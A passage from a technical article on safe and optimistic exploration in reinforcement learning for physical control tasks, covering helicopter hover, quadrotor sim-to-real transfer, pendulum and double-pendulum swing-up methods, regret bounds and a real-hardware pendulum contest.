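| 0.09 | more | no better than at 0.009 |

The baseline policy lost about 78,000 points per episode, as much as a helicopter would lose by staying 3.6 metres from the target throughout. At a σ of 0.0009, the learner more than halved this loss without crashing. When allowed a few crashes, it more than halved the loss again. The evolutionary method from Madrid did slightly better, losing about 14,300 points per episode, but it crashed significantly more often.

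García and Fernández call the policy learned at a σ of 0.009 near-optimal, which seems generous if they used the competition's scoring unchanged. A policy they also call near-optimal lost about 13,900 points per episode, equivalent to hovering 1.5 metres off target. Koppejan and Whiteson's ready-made policies lost about 216 points when they did not crash, equivalent to hovering less than 20 centimetres off target.

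The pole-balancing task starts with a pole balanced on a cart. The learner fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. More risk again gave a better policy and more failures, up to a σ of 0.00009. At ten times that value, failures increased and total reward fell.

Failures also became rarer with time. García and Fernández counted 243 failures at a σ of 0.00009, with 126 in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the remaining 8,000, so the rate more than halved. The reward is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is in the centre, so better policies stayed farther from the limits. Hovering is similar, because the reward is highest where the helicopter is safest.

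In other tasks, seeking reward can lead the learner towards danger. García and Fernández's simulated car had to park behind an obstacle, and the shortest route passed close to the obstacle. At the level of risk that earned the most reward, the car collided about 79 times in 500 trials.

PI-SRL identifies risky states without first crashing in them. García and Fernández compared it with an earlier method by Geibel and Wysotzki, which estimates the probability of a crash from its past crashes. On the hover task, the earlier method needed about 3,000 episodes before it could avoid risky states.

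Distance from familiar states is only a rough guide to danger, because an unfamiliar state may be harmless and a single bad action may cause a crash from a familiar one. García and Fernández were still looking for a way to detect familiar states that carry this risk. They also assume, without proof, that the baseline policy can usually bring the machine back. Koppejan and Whiteson's crash in 2009 shows how this assumption can fail. Later methods for an upright pendulum allow an experiment only after proving that the backup policy can recover.

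The quality of the first policy also matters. PI-SRL still learned to hover well from a policy that crashed occasionally, though with more crashes during learning. When the first policy crashed in nearly every episode, PI-SRL improved somewhat and then plateaued.

### Crashing in a simulator instead

All these crashes happened in a simulator, so they wasted only computing time. Each of García and Fernández's hover runs simulated up to 35 days of flight, far longer than anyone would let a learner that still crashes fly a real helicopter. It seems more sensible to let the learner crash as often as it needs to in a simulator, then transfer the finished policy to the real helicopter.

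Recent work with quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers, strongly supports this view. The policy in *RAPTOR* (2025) controls many different real quadrotors without further training. Its developers generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors, trained a separate policy for each by reinforcement learning, and then trained a single network with only 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. The network has a memory of what has just happened, so it can use an unfamiliar quadrotor's response to its first commands to adapt within milliseconds. The policy coped with wind, pokes and different propellers.

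This memory may explain why RAPTOR succeeds where Koppejan and Whiteson found no policy that was safe for all their varied helicopters. Their starting policies calculated the controls from the current state alone, so a given state produced the same controls on every helicopter.

A policy can also learn manoeuvres in simulation that would be dangerous to practise on a real aircraft. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained in simulation uses reverse thrust to get a fallen quadrotor off the ground and into a stable hover. It worked on the real aircraft indoors and outdoors, including on a slope, which the training had not explicitly included. *SkyJEPA* (2026) shows that a dynamics model learned entirely from simulated data can be used for planning during flight to guide a real quadrotor along varied paths.

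For a small quadrotor, learning in simulation first is clearly the better choice if the simulator closely matches the real aircraft. *RAPTOR* notes that ordinary policies trained by reinforcement learning can break down under small differences between simulation and reality. *E2E-Fly* (2026) obtained a close match by measuring the real aircraft's response, compensating for delays, modelling sensor noise and varying the simulated dynamics. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes varying air drag by up to 50 per cent either way and the response to the controls by up to 20 per cent. Choosing these ranges requires a good knowledge of the machine, which usually comes from flying it.

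Simulated and real flights still differ even after careful preparation. *ASTER* (2026) compares the two for a quadrotor with a hanging load. The top speeds agreed to within 6 per cent, but a single loop took more than a third longer in reality (1.34 seconds) than in simulation (0.98 seconds). In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), a real quadrotor reached all 12 of its goals but on one leg came up to 8 centimetres too close to an obstacle. Training with enlarged obstacles could allow for such errors if the size of the errors is known in advance.

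Helicopters are harder to simulate than quadrotors. Abbeel and colleagues fitted a rough model to real flights, but it was still badly wrong during aerobatics. The competition's simulator avoided most of this difficulty by ending the flight once the helicopter tilted more than 30 degrees.

Even an accurate simulator can become outdated, because wear and damage change the machine. In García and Fernández's parking task, one policy never hit anything while the random steering error had a standard deviation of 0.1, but it collided continually when they raised this to 0.3, even with σ at zero. A policy like RAPTOR's can adapt to changes that resemble its training examples, such as a different propeller, but a broken rotor blade may lie well outside them. *Online Adaptive Helicopter Control Using Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming* (Helder, van Kampen and Pavel, 2021) therefore studies helicopter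 controllers that keep learning in flight to cope with faults.

Learning in simulation can also be combined with careful exploration. PI-SRL needs a baseline policy that is safe but not necessarily good, which could be learned in a simulator. The learner could then make small changes to that policy on the real machine to correct for the simulator's errors. After a repair or noticeable wear, someone would have to check that the baseline policy was still safe before relying on it again.

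## A helicopter that learns to hover in mid-air

Every entrant in the helicopter competition had a baseline policy that never crashed. In *Optimism-Driven Exploration for Nonlinear Systems*, Moldovan, Levine, Jordan and Abbeel (2015) set a harder problem. Their learner took control of a simulated helicopter 20 metres above the ground, without a model of how it responds, and had to learn to hover during that flight, with no reset.

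An object in free fall covers 20 metres in about two seconds, which leaves no time for a long series of small experiments. Doing nothing is also unsafe, because the helicopter falls. Moldovan and colleagues used an optimistic method, in which the computer plans for the most favourable plausible dynamics. It refits its model and replans throughout the flight.

### Virtual controls

An optimistic planner has to choose the controls and also the dynamics under which they would work best. Searching through every function that fits the data is impractical. Moldovan and colleagues instead gave the planner extra controls that alter the model's predictions. In discrete time, the planner solves

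minimise Σₜ C(xₜ, uₜ) over all uₜ and ξₜ

subject to xₜ₊₁ = μ(xₜ, uₜ) + σ(xₜ, uₜ) ξₜ and −1 ≤ ξₜ ≤ 1

Here C is the cost of a step, μ is the model's best prediction of the next state, and σ is the standard deviation expressing its model uncertainty. The virtual controls ξₜ, one for each predicted quantity, let the planner pick any outcome within one standard deviation of the best prediction. The computer sends only the real controls, uₜ, to the machine.

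The virtual controls act like an imaginary motor that is strong where the model is uncertain and has no effect where the data have determined the dynamics. Adding them leaves an ordinary control problem with more controls, so the planner needs no special method.

In this example, a helicopter moves only vertically. Its upward acceleration, in metres per second squared, is k a − 9.8, where a is the thrust control, between 0 and 1, and k is an unknown lift coefficient. The estimate of k is 9 with a standard deviation of 3, and the true value is 11.

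A planner that uses only the best estimate of k predicts that the helicopter will accelerate downwards at 0.8 even at full thrust, and therefore that no setting can hold it up. If thrust is penalised heavily enough, the planner leaves it at zero. The recordings then contain no information about k, because k is multiplied by the thrust, so the estimate stays at 9 as the helicopter falls.

The optimistic planner can choose any k from 6 to 12. With a k of 12, full thrust would accelerate the helicopter upwards at 2.2, so the planner applies full thrust. The helicopter actually accelerates at 1.2. Apart from noise, this one measurement gives a k of 11, which means a thrust setting of 0.89 will hold the helicopter level. If k had been 12, the first plan would have worked unchanged. If k had been 7, full thrust would have shown that the helicopter was too weak to hover with any control.

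The same reasoning applies to more complicated plans. If the machine follows an optimistic plan, it does as well as any of the plausible dynamics would allow. If it departs from the plan, and the true dynamics are within the permitted range, it first departs where the model was uncertain. Data from there reduce the uncertainty, so the planner cannot keep making the same mistake for long.

One standard deviation is a narrow range, however. If the errors in a helicopter's six accelerations (three linear and three rotational) were independent and followed bell curves, all six would fall within it only about 10 per cent of the time. Moldovan and colleagues' method can still work when the truth lies outside the range, because new data keep correcting the estimate, but the argument above no longer guarantees that it will.

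### A patchwork of linear pieces

The model has to become useful within seconds. Moldovan and colleagues used a mixture of linear models, each describing the dynamics for one group of similar recordings. A statistical method called a Dirichlet process adds a model when the existing ones explain the new data poorly, so the number of models is not fixed in advance.

A pendulum needs more than one linear piece because a straight line can fit gravity's torque well near the hanging position or near upright, but not both. Near hanging, gravity pulls the rod back with a torque roughly proportional to its angle from hanging, while near upright it pushes the rod away from the top with a torque roughly proportional to its angle from upright. For Gymnasium's rod, a line fitted near hanging would predict a restoring torque of 15.7 newton-metres at upright, where the true torque is zero.

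Each piece needs little data. A linear equation for one of the helicopter's accelerations has at most 17 unknown numbers, one for each of the twelve state variables and four controls, plus a constant. At ten recordings per second, the computer would have 17 recordings in under two seconds, though it would need more because of noise and repetitive controls. Moldovan's thesis, *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the mixture as a good balance between compactness and flexibility.

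### Five seconds to a hover

The learner brought the helicopter to a hover after 5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The helicopter lost 3.5 metres of height on average and never more than 12 metres. PILCO needed 32 seconds of flight and eight resets, but a real helicopter cannot be reset in mid-air.

In a second helicopter test, the engine failed. The learner started with the dynamics of normal flight and took 8 seconds to learn how they had changed. Moldovan and colleagues also tested their method on three swing-up tasks.

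| Simulated task | Interaction time |
|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 3.9 s |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 10 s |
| Double pendulum swing-up | 17 s |
| Helicopter hover | 5 s |
| Helicopter recovery after engine failure | 8 s |

The method succeeded every time, from at least 20 starts. The helicopter has far more state variables than the double pendulum but took less than a third of the time. One likely reason is that a helicopter near hover behaves almost linearly, whereas a double pendulum has to pass through very different positions on its way up.

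The comparison with PILCO favours the optimistic method, which had an easier goal. It only had to reach a particular state and could plan a single path there from wherever the machine was, whereas PILCO has to produce a policy that works in every state the machine is likely to visit.

Planning was also very slow. Each second of flight took about 100 seconds of computing, so learning to hover took about eight minutes. The simulator can pause while the computer plans, but a real helicopter would have fallen to the ground long before the first few plans were ready. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Parametrized Physical Models and Optimism-Driven Exploration* (Xie, Patil and colleagues, 2015) describes a faster version that starts with the form of the equations of motion.

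### Learning faster than the helicopter falls

Moldovan and colleagues' planner had no safety constraint. The helicopter stayed in the air because the computer learned to control it before it had fallen 20 metres. In the worst run it fell 12 metres, so it would have crashed if it had started at a height of 10 metres. All 20 runs succeeded, but at 95 per cent confidence that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

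In the lift example, the optimistic action happened to be the safest, because full thrust was the best way both to learn k and to slow the fall. Learning and safety can conflict when the danger comes from acting too late or too boldly.

Suppose the estimate of k has improved to 12, with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is still 11. The helicopter is descending at a steady 4 metres per second, and the planner has to land it gently but as soon as possible. With an optimistic k of 13, full thrust decelerates the helicopter at 3.2 metres per second squared and stops it within 2.5 metres, so the planner can wait until it is 2.5 metres above the ground before applying full thrust. With the true k of 11, the deceleration is only 1.2 metres per second squared, and the helicopter hits the ground at 3.2 metres per second. Replanning doesn't help, because the helicopter is already at full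 thrust.

A pessimistic planner would assume a k of 11 and start braking 6.7 metres up. But pessimism alone would not have helped at the start, when k could have been as low as 6 and no plan would have looked safe. Later swing-up methods combine optimism about the reward with pessimism about the safety limits.

Moldovan's thesis covers safe exploration and optimistic exploration in separate chapters. In a third chapter, Moldovan argues that average performance is the wrong objective when a system cannot be restarted and has only one attempt. This objection applies to the mid-air test, where the average loss was 3.5 metres but one helicopter lost 21 metres.

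### A pendulum that stays still

A hanging pendulum is safe when the motor is off, unlike a falling helicopter. This can stop a learner from exploring at all, as Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) show in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*. They describe Moldovan and colleagues' strategy as a heuristic that can be implemented but takes a lot of computation, and they build on it in their method, H-UCRL.

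The virtual controls in H-UCRL are called "hallucinated" controls. H-UCRL multiplies the standard deviation by a factor β, which in theory is large enough that the permitted range contains the true dynamics with high probability. Between trials, it learns both the policy and a rule for choosing the virtual controls. A planner that runs during the trial can start from these two instead of from scratch.

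Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with a greedy learner, which maximises the expected reward averaged over its model uncertainty, on a simulated pendulum. They gave a reward only when the pendulum was near upright and subtracted a penalty for torque. Without the torque penalty, both learned to swing the pendulum up. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the greedy learner succeeded only some of the time. At 0.2, it left the pendulum hanging, while H-UCRL still swung it up reliably.

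To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose reaching upright earns 100 points, the torque for a swing-up incurs a 10-point penalty, and the model's estimated chance of success is 5 per cent. An attempt would then lose 5 points on average, so the greedy learner keeps the motor off. Its new recordings show only a pendulum at rest, so the estimate stays at 5 per cent and the learner never tries. H-UCRL plans as if the attempt will succeed, for a gain of 90 points, so it tries.

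Curi and colleagues count PILCO among the greedy methods. Its saturating cost makes it favour uncertain states far from the target, but in the earlier example that uncertainty lowered the expected cost per step by only about 0.15. A torque penalty larger than that would cancel the benefit.

Optimism matters less when the reward guides the learner all the way to the goal. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, in which the reward fell steadily with distance from the target, greedy learning did as well as H-UCRL. When Curi and colleagues changed the reaching task to reward the arm only near the target, H-UCRL did better, particularly with larger torque penalties. On a simulated running robot, H-UCRL learned faster than greedy learning even without a penalty.

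Engineers often penalise torque to keep a controller from straining its machine. Curi and colleagues' results suggest that such a penalty protects the machine less when the learner is optimistic. The penalty doesn't apply to the virtual controls, so a plan can rely on them to make a heavily penalised manoeuvre appear to incur only a small penalty. The real motor then carries out its part of the plan without the virtual controls, and the learner keeps trying until it has enough data to rule the manoeuvre out or the machine completes it.

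### What a regret bound promises

Theorists measure the cost of learning by regret, which adds up how much worse the learner does in each episode than the best policy would have done:

R_T = Σₜ (learner's cost in episode t − cost of the best policy)

If R_T grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, the average shortfall tends to zero.

Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, prove such a bound for machines that obey

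xₜ₊₁ = W φ(xₜ, uₜ) + noise

where the function φ is known and W is a table of unknown numbers. This includes the linear case in Abbeel and Ng's theorem. The algorithm, LC3, keeps a range of values for W that fit all the data so far. Before each episode, it chooses the policy and the W in this range that together give the lowest predicted cost.

Let d be the number of outputs of φ, n the number of state variables and H the number of steps in an episode, with d + n at least H. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most of order

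√( d (d + n) H³ T )

apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore falls with the square root of T, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

For a small problem with d = 10, n = 4 and H = 10, the regret bound is about 374 √T, even without its constants and logarithms. Each episode adds at most 10 to the regret, so the total can never exceed 10 T. The bound falls below this limit only after about 1,400 episodes, whereas Moldovan and colleagues' helicopter learned to hover in its first episode.

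Like Abbeel and Ng's theorem, the bound gives little protection against accidents, because a crash that adds the full 10 points is only a small part of a regret of several thousand. Kakade and colleagues warn that learning algorithms could do physical harm if their assumptions or cost functions are wrong for the application.

Curi and colleagues also prove a bound for H-UCRL, but it contains β raised to the power of the number of steps in the episode. With a β of 2 and 50 steps, this factor alone is about 10¹⁵. Kakade and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by assuming normally distributed noise and a planner that solves LC3's planning problem exactly. That problem is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for solving every case.

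In their experiments, they replaced optimism with Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible model at random and plans as if it were true. On the acrobot, this version scored 95 after 200,000 time steps, compared with −394 for PILCO and 178 for a planner that knew the true dynamics. But when Curi and colleagues tested Thompson sampling on their pendulum, it failed at the higher torque penalty, and they suspect that their approximate models were too similar for a random draw to produce enough exploration.

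These bounds assume a reset after every episode. *NeoRL* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound for an optimistic learner that learns from a single unbroken run, as the helicopter did. The proof assumes that the dynamics are continuous and the system's energy is bounded. The bound applies to the average cost over a long run, so it doesn't limit how far a helicopter can drop in the first few seconds.

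### Exploring only to improve the model

All these learners explore because they want to complete a task. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, removed the task. Their method, OPAX, looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

Σₜ Σⱼ log( 1 + σⱼ²(xₜ, uₜ) / s² )

where σⱼ is the model uncertainty about state variable j and s is the standard deviation of the noise. A variable whose uncertainty equals the noise adds 0.7 to the sum, and one whose uncertainty is ten times the noise adds 4.6. The planner uses virtual controls here too, this time to choose the plausible dynamics that would lead to the most informative states.

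OPAX's model uncertainty provably tends to zero in every state that some permitted policy can reach, if the model is a Gaussian process with a common similarity function, such as PILCO's. In simulation, OPAX reduced the uncertainty about a pendulum faster than random torques did. When the model was a Gaussian process, simpler methods did about as well. They also explored where the model was uncertain, but planned with its best estimate or with random draws from it.

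This exploration let a planner use OPAX's model for several tasks, such as swinging the pendulum up or keeping it hanging still. H-UCRL did as well as OPAX on the tasks it had trained for but far worse on new ones, because it had explored only the states that mattered for its training task.

Having a task helps safety by limiting the states a learner needs to visit. Learning to hover doesn't require visiting most of the states in which a helicopter is upside down or close to the ground. OPAX's objective doesn't discourage visiting them, and its guarantee covers every reachable state, including those just before a crash. Such a method suits a sturdy pendulum or a simulator much better than an aircraft.

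### A bonus in place of the virtual controls

Virtual controls require much more computation on large machines, because the planner needs one for each state variable. They increase a helicopter's controls from four to 16. A simulated humanoid in a standard set of test problems has 21 controls and 67 state variables, so the planner would have to handle 88 controls.

Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, do without them. Their planner uses the model's best prediction of the dynamics and adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward:

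maximise Σₜ [ r(xₜ, uₜ) + λ |σ(xₜ, uₜ)| ]

If λ is large enough, then with high probability this total is at least as high as the true expected reward of every policy. The planner is therefore still optimistic, although it never searches for favourable dynamics. It is greedy when λ is zero, and as λ grows without limit it explores only to reduce uncertainty, much as OPAX does.

Deisenroth and colleagues had suggested a similar bonus for PILCO that rewards a high standard deviation of the cost. But far from the target, PILCO's cost is close to 1 whatever happens, so its standard deviation can be tiny even when the model's predictions are very uncertain. SOMBRL's bonus depends on uncertainty about the next state, so it does not vanish there.

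SOMBRL has regret bounds for learning with and without resets. In simulated tests on a pendulum and on a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, it did better than H-UCRL, which needed about three times as much computation. Sukhija and colleagues think H-UCRL did worse because its planning problem is harder to solve in practice.

They also tested optimism on a real machine, a small radio-controlled car that had to drift into a parking space. The car earned a reward only near the goal. The optimistic version learned the manoeuvre in 20 trials. The greedy version succeeded in one of five attempts and in the others learned to stay where it started, as Curi and colleagues' greedy learner had left the pendulum hanging. The experiment measured success at parking and had no safety constraint. A toy-sized car on an open floor can survive a bad trial, so this is weak evidence about machines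 that a bad trial would destroy.

*Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (Iten, Treven and colleagues, 2025) extends the bonus to dynamics written as differential equations, the form Moldovan and colleagues had used. The computer then also has to decide when to measure the machine. Uncertainty builds up between measurements, so the guarantee requires more measurements in each new episode.

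### When the machine changes

All these methods keep every recording because they assume the dynamics stay the same. Wear or damage can make old recordings wrong without increasing the model's uncertainty, because a Gaussian process's variance depends only on the recorded inputs. After a thousand recordings from a healthy motor, the variance stays very low even if the motor has since weakened, so an optimistic planner has no reason to explore further.

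*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a second term to the usual limit on the model's error. This term grows with the total change in the dynamics since the oldest recording still in use. To keep it small, the method discards data, either by deleting all of it at regular intervals or by keeping only the most recent episodes. The model becomes out of date if old data is kept too long, but discarding data too soon leaves too little to fit a good model.

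They tested this on Gymnasium's pendulum by lowering the torque limit from 2 newton-metres to 1, starting in the tenth episode. At the lower limit, the first push lifts the rod 23 degrees instead of 49, so a swing-up timed for the stronger motor no longer works. SOMBRL, which kept all its data, never adapted, but both versions that forgot old data recovered. On a real radio-controlled car whose maximum throttle began to fall in episode 14, the learner that deleted its data could still park after 30 episodes, while SOMBRL could not.

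Deleting data makes exploration less safe in a way that these tests did not measure. The model's uncertainty rises again for states it could once predict well, so an optimistic planner tends to return to them, including any that are dangerous. For the engine failure, Moldovan and colleagues' learner had used what it learned from normal flight as a starting point.

Iten and colleagues also assume that the dynamics change only between episodes, although they say their analysis can be extended to changes within one. They leave open the case of a machine that keeps changing and can never be reset.

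## A double pendulum and the value of knowing its equations

Moldovan and colleagues' optimistic learner took 17 seconds to swing up a double pendulum. Xie and colleagues reduced the time to about 5 seconds by building the form of the equations of motion, but not the masses and lengths, into the learner.

### How two links move each other

The joint at the pivot is the shoulder, and the joint between the two links is the elbow. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the angles of the inner and outer links from the hanging position, and ω₁ and ω₂ their angular velocities. Without friction, the inner link obeys

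a dω₁/dt + b cos(θ₁ − θ₂) dω₂/dt + b sin(θ₁ − θ₂) ω₂² + c sin θ₁ = T₁

where T₁ is the net torque of the motors on the inner link, and a, b and c depend on the masses, the lengths and gravity. A single pendulum has only the terms with a and c. The terms with b come from the outer link, which pushes the inner link when it speeds up and pulls on it whenever it turns at an angle to it.

This pull can be stronger than the motors. In the double pendulum that Deisenroth and colleagues simulated for PILCO, each link is 1 metre long and weighs half a kilogram, which makes b equal to 0.25. If the outer link turns at 6 radians per second at right angles to the inner one, it pulls with 9 newton-metres, while each motor can deliver only 3.

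Small errors also grow faster with two links. Near upright, with the motor off, an error in the predicted angle of a single one-metre rod doubles about every 0.18 seconds, while for this double pendulum it can double every 0.10 seconds. After half a second, an error of a tenth of a degree grows to about 0.7 degrees for the single rod and up to 3.6 degrees for the double pendulum. PILCO's model predicts a tenth of a second ahead and builds each prediction on the last, so near upright an error can double at every step.

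### Why three newton-metres are not enough

Each link in PILCO's simulation weighs 4.9 newtons. When both stretch out horizontally, the weight of the inner link acts half a metre from the shoulder and that of the outer link 1.5 metres from it. The shoulder motor would have to hold

4.9 × 0.5 + 4.9 × 1.5 = 9.8 newton-metres

which is more than three times its limit. Folding the outer link back along the inner one halves this torque, but 4.9 newton-metres is still too much. The elbow motor needs only 2.5 newton-metres to hold the outer link horizontal, so it can raise that link to any angle while the inner link hangs still.

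Lifting both links from hanging to upright takes 19.6 joules. Half a turn of the shoulder at full torque supplies only 9.4 joules, so the pendulum has to build up energy by swinging back and forth, as a single pendulum with a weak motor does. Each motor adds energy when it pushes in the direction its joint is turning.

### Swinging up with a motor only at the elbow

The acrobot has no motor at the shoulder, so nothing can push the inner link round its pivot directly. Without friction, its energy changes at the rate

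dE/dt = u (ω₂ − ω₁)

where u is the elbow torque and ω₂ − ω₁ is the speed at which the elbow bends. Simply pushing along the elbow's motion would add energy, but much of it could go into spinning the outer link while the inner one barely rises.

Spong (1995), in *The Swing Up Control Problem for the Acrobot*, gave the elbow a target angle that depends on the motion of the inner link:

target angle = (2α/π) arctan ω₁

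The elbow bends in the direction the inner link is swinging, as a gymnast on a high bar kicks the legs forward during a forward swing. It bends by half of α when the inner link turns at 1 radian per second, and never by more than α. With a suitable α, the swings get wider until both links are nearly upright, where a separate controller catches and balances them. When the acrobot is at rest, the target is a straight elbow, so it needs a small push to start.

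Spong's controller uses the pendulum's masses and lengths to calculate the torque that makes the elbow follow the target, though the target itself doesn't include them. The balancing controller needs them too. A learner that doesn't know them has to move the machine to find them, or to find a policy that works without them.

### PILCO with two motors

Deisenroth and colleagues put a motor at each joint. This removes the acrobot's main difficulty, but the policy must coordinate two torques. Their policy used 100 bell-shaped functions and had 812 adjustable parameters, compared with 305 for the cart-pole.

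The saturating cost gives even less guidance than it did for the cart-pole. Its width is half a metre, and the tip of the hanging pendulum is 4 metres from the target, so the cost there differs from 1 by about one part in 10¹⁴. The cost doesn't fall noticeably until the tip rises above the shoulder, so early progress again depends on uncertain forecasts.

Each trial lasted 2.5 seconds. The policies began to succeed after about 20 seconds of data, or eight trials, and about 95 per cent of tests succeeded after 50 seconds, or 20 trials. The faster straight-line approximation reached only about 80 per cent. A real double pendulum would have gone through at least eight mostly unsuccessful trials, with only the torque limits restricting the speed of its joints.

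### Unknown numbers in known equations

PILCO's model has to discover from data that gravity pulls hardest on a horizontal link and hardly at all near upright. Anyone who can see how the links connect can write this down in advance. For a single pendulum, Xie and colleagues write the equation of motion as

p₁ dω/dt + p₂ ω + p₃ sin θ = u

where p₁ is the moment of inertia, p₂ the friction coefficient and p₃ the gravity torque at horizontal. The motion is nonlinear, but the three unknown numbers only multiply quantities that the computer can measure or calculate.

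Without noise, three recordings are enough to find them. Take a rod of 1 metre and 1 kilogram, with these invented measurements:

- The rod hangs at rest, and a torque of 1 newton-metre accelerates it at 3 radians per second squared. So p₁ is 1/3.
- The rod is momentarily at rest 30 degrees from hanging with the motor off, and accelerates back at 7.36. So p₃ is 4.9.
- The rod passes the lowest point at 2 radians per second with the motor off, and slows down at 0.6. So p₂ is 0.1.

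The fitted equation correctly predicts what happens near the top, even though none of these recordings comes from there. A Gaussian process like PILCO's would fit the same three points, but its predictions for the rest of the circle would remain almost completely uncertain. Knowing the equation also makes data collection safer, because gentle movements near the hanging position can show how the machine will behave in states that would be risky to visit.

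Real measurements contain noise, so the computer uses many of them and chooses the numbers that minimise the sum of squared differences between the two sides of the equation. It can repeat this calculation, called ordinary least squares, after every new measurement. The double pendulum has eight unknown numbers, four for each link. With 50 recordings a second and one equation per link, the computer collects 100 equations a second, but many of them add little new information when the movement is repetitive.

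### Optimism that shrinks with the data

Xie and colleagues kept Moldovan and colleagues' virtual controls, which let a planner assume favourable dynamics, but replaced the careful estimate of model uncertainty with a simple rule. The virtual controls ξ add directly to the predicted accelerations, and the planner minimises

Σ [ C(x, u) + (1/m) |ξ|² ] with m = c/N

where C is the cost of the task, N is the number of recordings so far and c is a constant that sets the amount of exploration. With 50 recordings after one second and 250 after five, the same imaginary help becomes five times as expensive. The rule follows the behaviour of an average, whose variance falls roughly as 1/N.

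The rule reduces optimism based on the number of recordings, regardless of what they contain. A thousand recordings of a pendulum hanging still would reduce it as much as a thousand recordings of varied motion, although they would provide almost no information about the pendulum's inertia. The rule works best when the task keeps the machine moving.

Learning starts with a random torque. If the first fitted numbers are so bad that the planner's forecast diverges, the computer temporarily uses a crude model in which torques simply accelerate the joints. This stage usually lasts less than a second.

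### Five seconds against fifty

Xie and colleagues ran 50 simulated trials of each task and compared the interaction times with earlier results. They also ran the same planner with the true dynamics to find out how much of the time went into learning.

| Method | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with the true dynamics | 3.04 s | 7.44 s | 3.70 s |
| Known form, unknown masses and lengths | 3.28 s | 8.31 s | 4.98 s |
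| Moldovan and colleagues' optimistic method | 3.9 s | 10 s | 17 s |
| PILCO | 12 s | 17.5 s | 50 s |

On the double pendulum, not knowing the masses and lengths added only 1.3 seconds on average. Judging by the earlier optimistic method, also not knowing the form of the equations added another 12 seconds. Planning 5 seconds of motion took about 4 seconds of computing, whereas the earlier method had needed about a hundred times as long as the motion itself.

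The comparison favours the new method in several ways. Xie and colleagues call it "somewhat unequal" because their learner starts with more knowledge. Their learner also measures accelerations, which PILCO does not need. Their links were half a metre long with a torque limit of 2 newton-metres, about 41 per cent of the torque needed to hold both links horizontal, compared with 31 per cent for PILCO's pendulum. Their trials ended when the tip came within 0.05 units of its target, whereas PILCO's policy had to keep the tip near the target for half a second, from many slightly different starts.

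All of these double-pendulum results came from simulations in which the pendulum obeyed equations of exactly the form the learner assumed. Such equations may describe the friction in a real joint badly. Xie and colleagues did not test their method on a real machine, though they point out that engineers had already used least squares to fit models of real robots.

A simulated arm with seven joints and 70 unknown parameters reached all ten target poses in every trial, with average times of 4 to 11 seconds. With the true dynamics, most of the poses took 1 to 3 seconds, so not knowing the dynamics added far more time here than on the double pendulum. The planner penalised torque and distance from the target, but no constraint ruled out fast or awkward movements while the parameter estimates were still wrong.

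### A double pendulum on a real track

*A Reinforcement Learning Strategy for the Swing-Up* (Hesse, Timmermann and colleagues, 2018) applied PILCO to a real double pendulum on a cart, with three degrees of freedom and one motor, which drives the cart. The cart could travel 60 centimetres to either side. PILCO had previously solved the swing-up in simulation on an endless track, where the final motion took the cart 1.4 metres from the centre.

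To keep the cart on the real track, they added a penalty that starts 10 centimetres before each end:

penalty = 10 × (distance from the centre − 0.5 metres)

The penalty at the end of the track was 1 per time step, no more than the maximum of either of the two saturating costs for failing to reach upright. Similar penalties discouraged cart speeds above 3.5 metres per second and more than four full turns of a link. They also limited the cart's acceleration to 30 metres per second squared, although the motor allowed 100.

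Even with these precautions, there was little time or distance to correct a mistake. A cart that starts at rest in the middle of the track and moves at the permitted acceleration reaches the end in 0.2 seconds, or four time steps. A cart that enters the last 10 centimetres at 3.5 metres per second needs 20 centimetres to stop at that acceleration.

The learner violated the limits in the first few trials, when its model was poor, and then learned to stay within them. It first brought the pendulum close to upright in trial 10. Hesse and colleagues lengthened the trials from 3 to 6 seconds as the policy improved, so that it learned to swing the pendulum up first and to balance it afterwards. Learning the task took 27 trials, and in the final motion the cart moved no more than 40 centimetres from the centre. They had first tested the whole procedure in simulation, which kept mistakes in the procedure's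 design from reaching the real machine, but the early policies still made mistakes on it.

### Contests on real hardware

Since 2023, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and partner universities have organised a series of contests called "AI Olympics with RealAIGym", which compare learning methods and planners on the same real double pendulums. Entrants may drive only one joint, either the elbow (an acrobot) or the shoulder (a pendubot).

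Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence*, describe the second contest, held in 2024. The links were 20 and 30 centimetres long and carried a half-kilogram weight. The organisers supplied estimates of the masses and other parameters. Each trial lasted 10 seconds, with bursts of torque on both joints at times the controller did not know, and succeeded if the tip was near its highest point at the end. Entrants could apply up to 0.5 newton-metres at the free joint to cancel friction. The score was

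S = success × [ 1 − (1/5) Σ tanh(wᵢ cᵢ) ]

where success is 0 or 1, and the five costs cᵢ measure the swing-up time, the energy, the torque, the jerkiness of the torque and the speed. A violent swing-up therefore scored less than a gentle one, but a failed trial scored zero however roughly it treated the machine.

All four finalists used reinforcement learning.

| Method | Acrobot score in simulation | Real acrobot | Real pendubot |
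|---|---|---|---|
| MC-PILCO | 0.31 | 0.36 (10 of 10 succeeded) | 0.64 (10 of 10) |
| AR-EAPO | 0.63 | 0.34 (8 of 10) | 0.65 (10 of 10) |
| HistorySAC | 0.66 | 0.03 (1 of 10) | 0.34 (7 of 10) |
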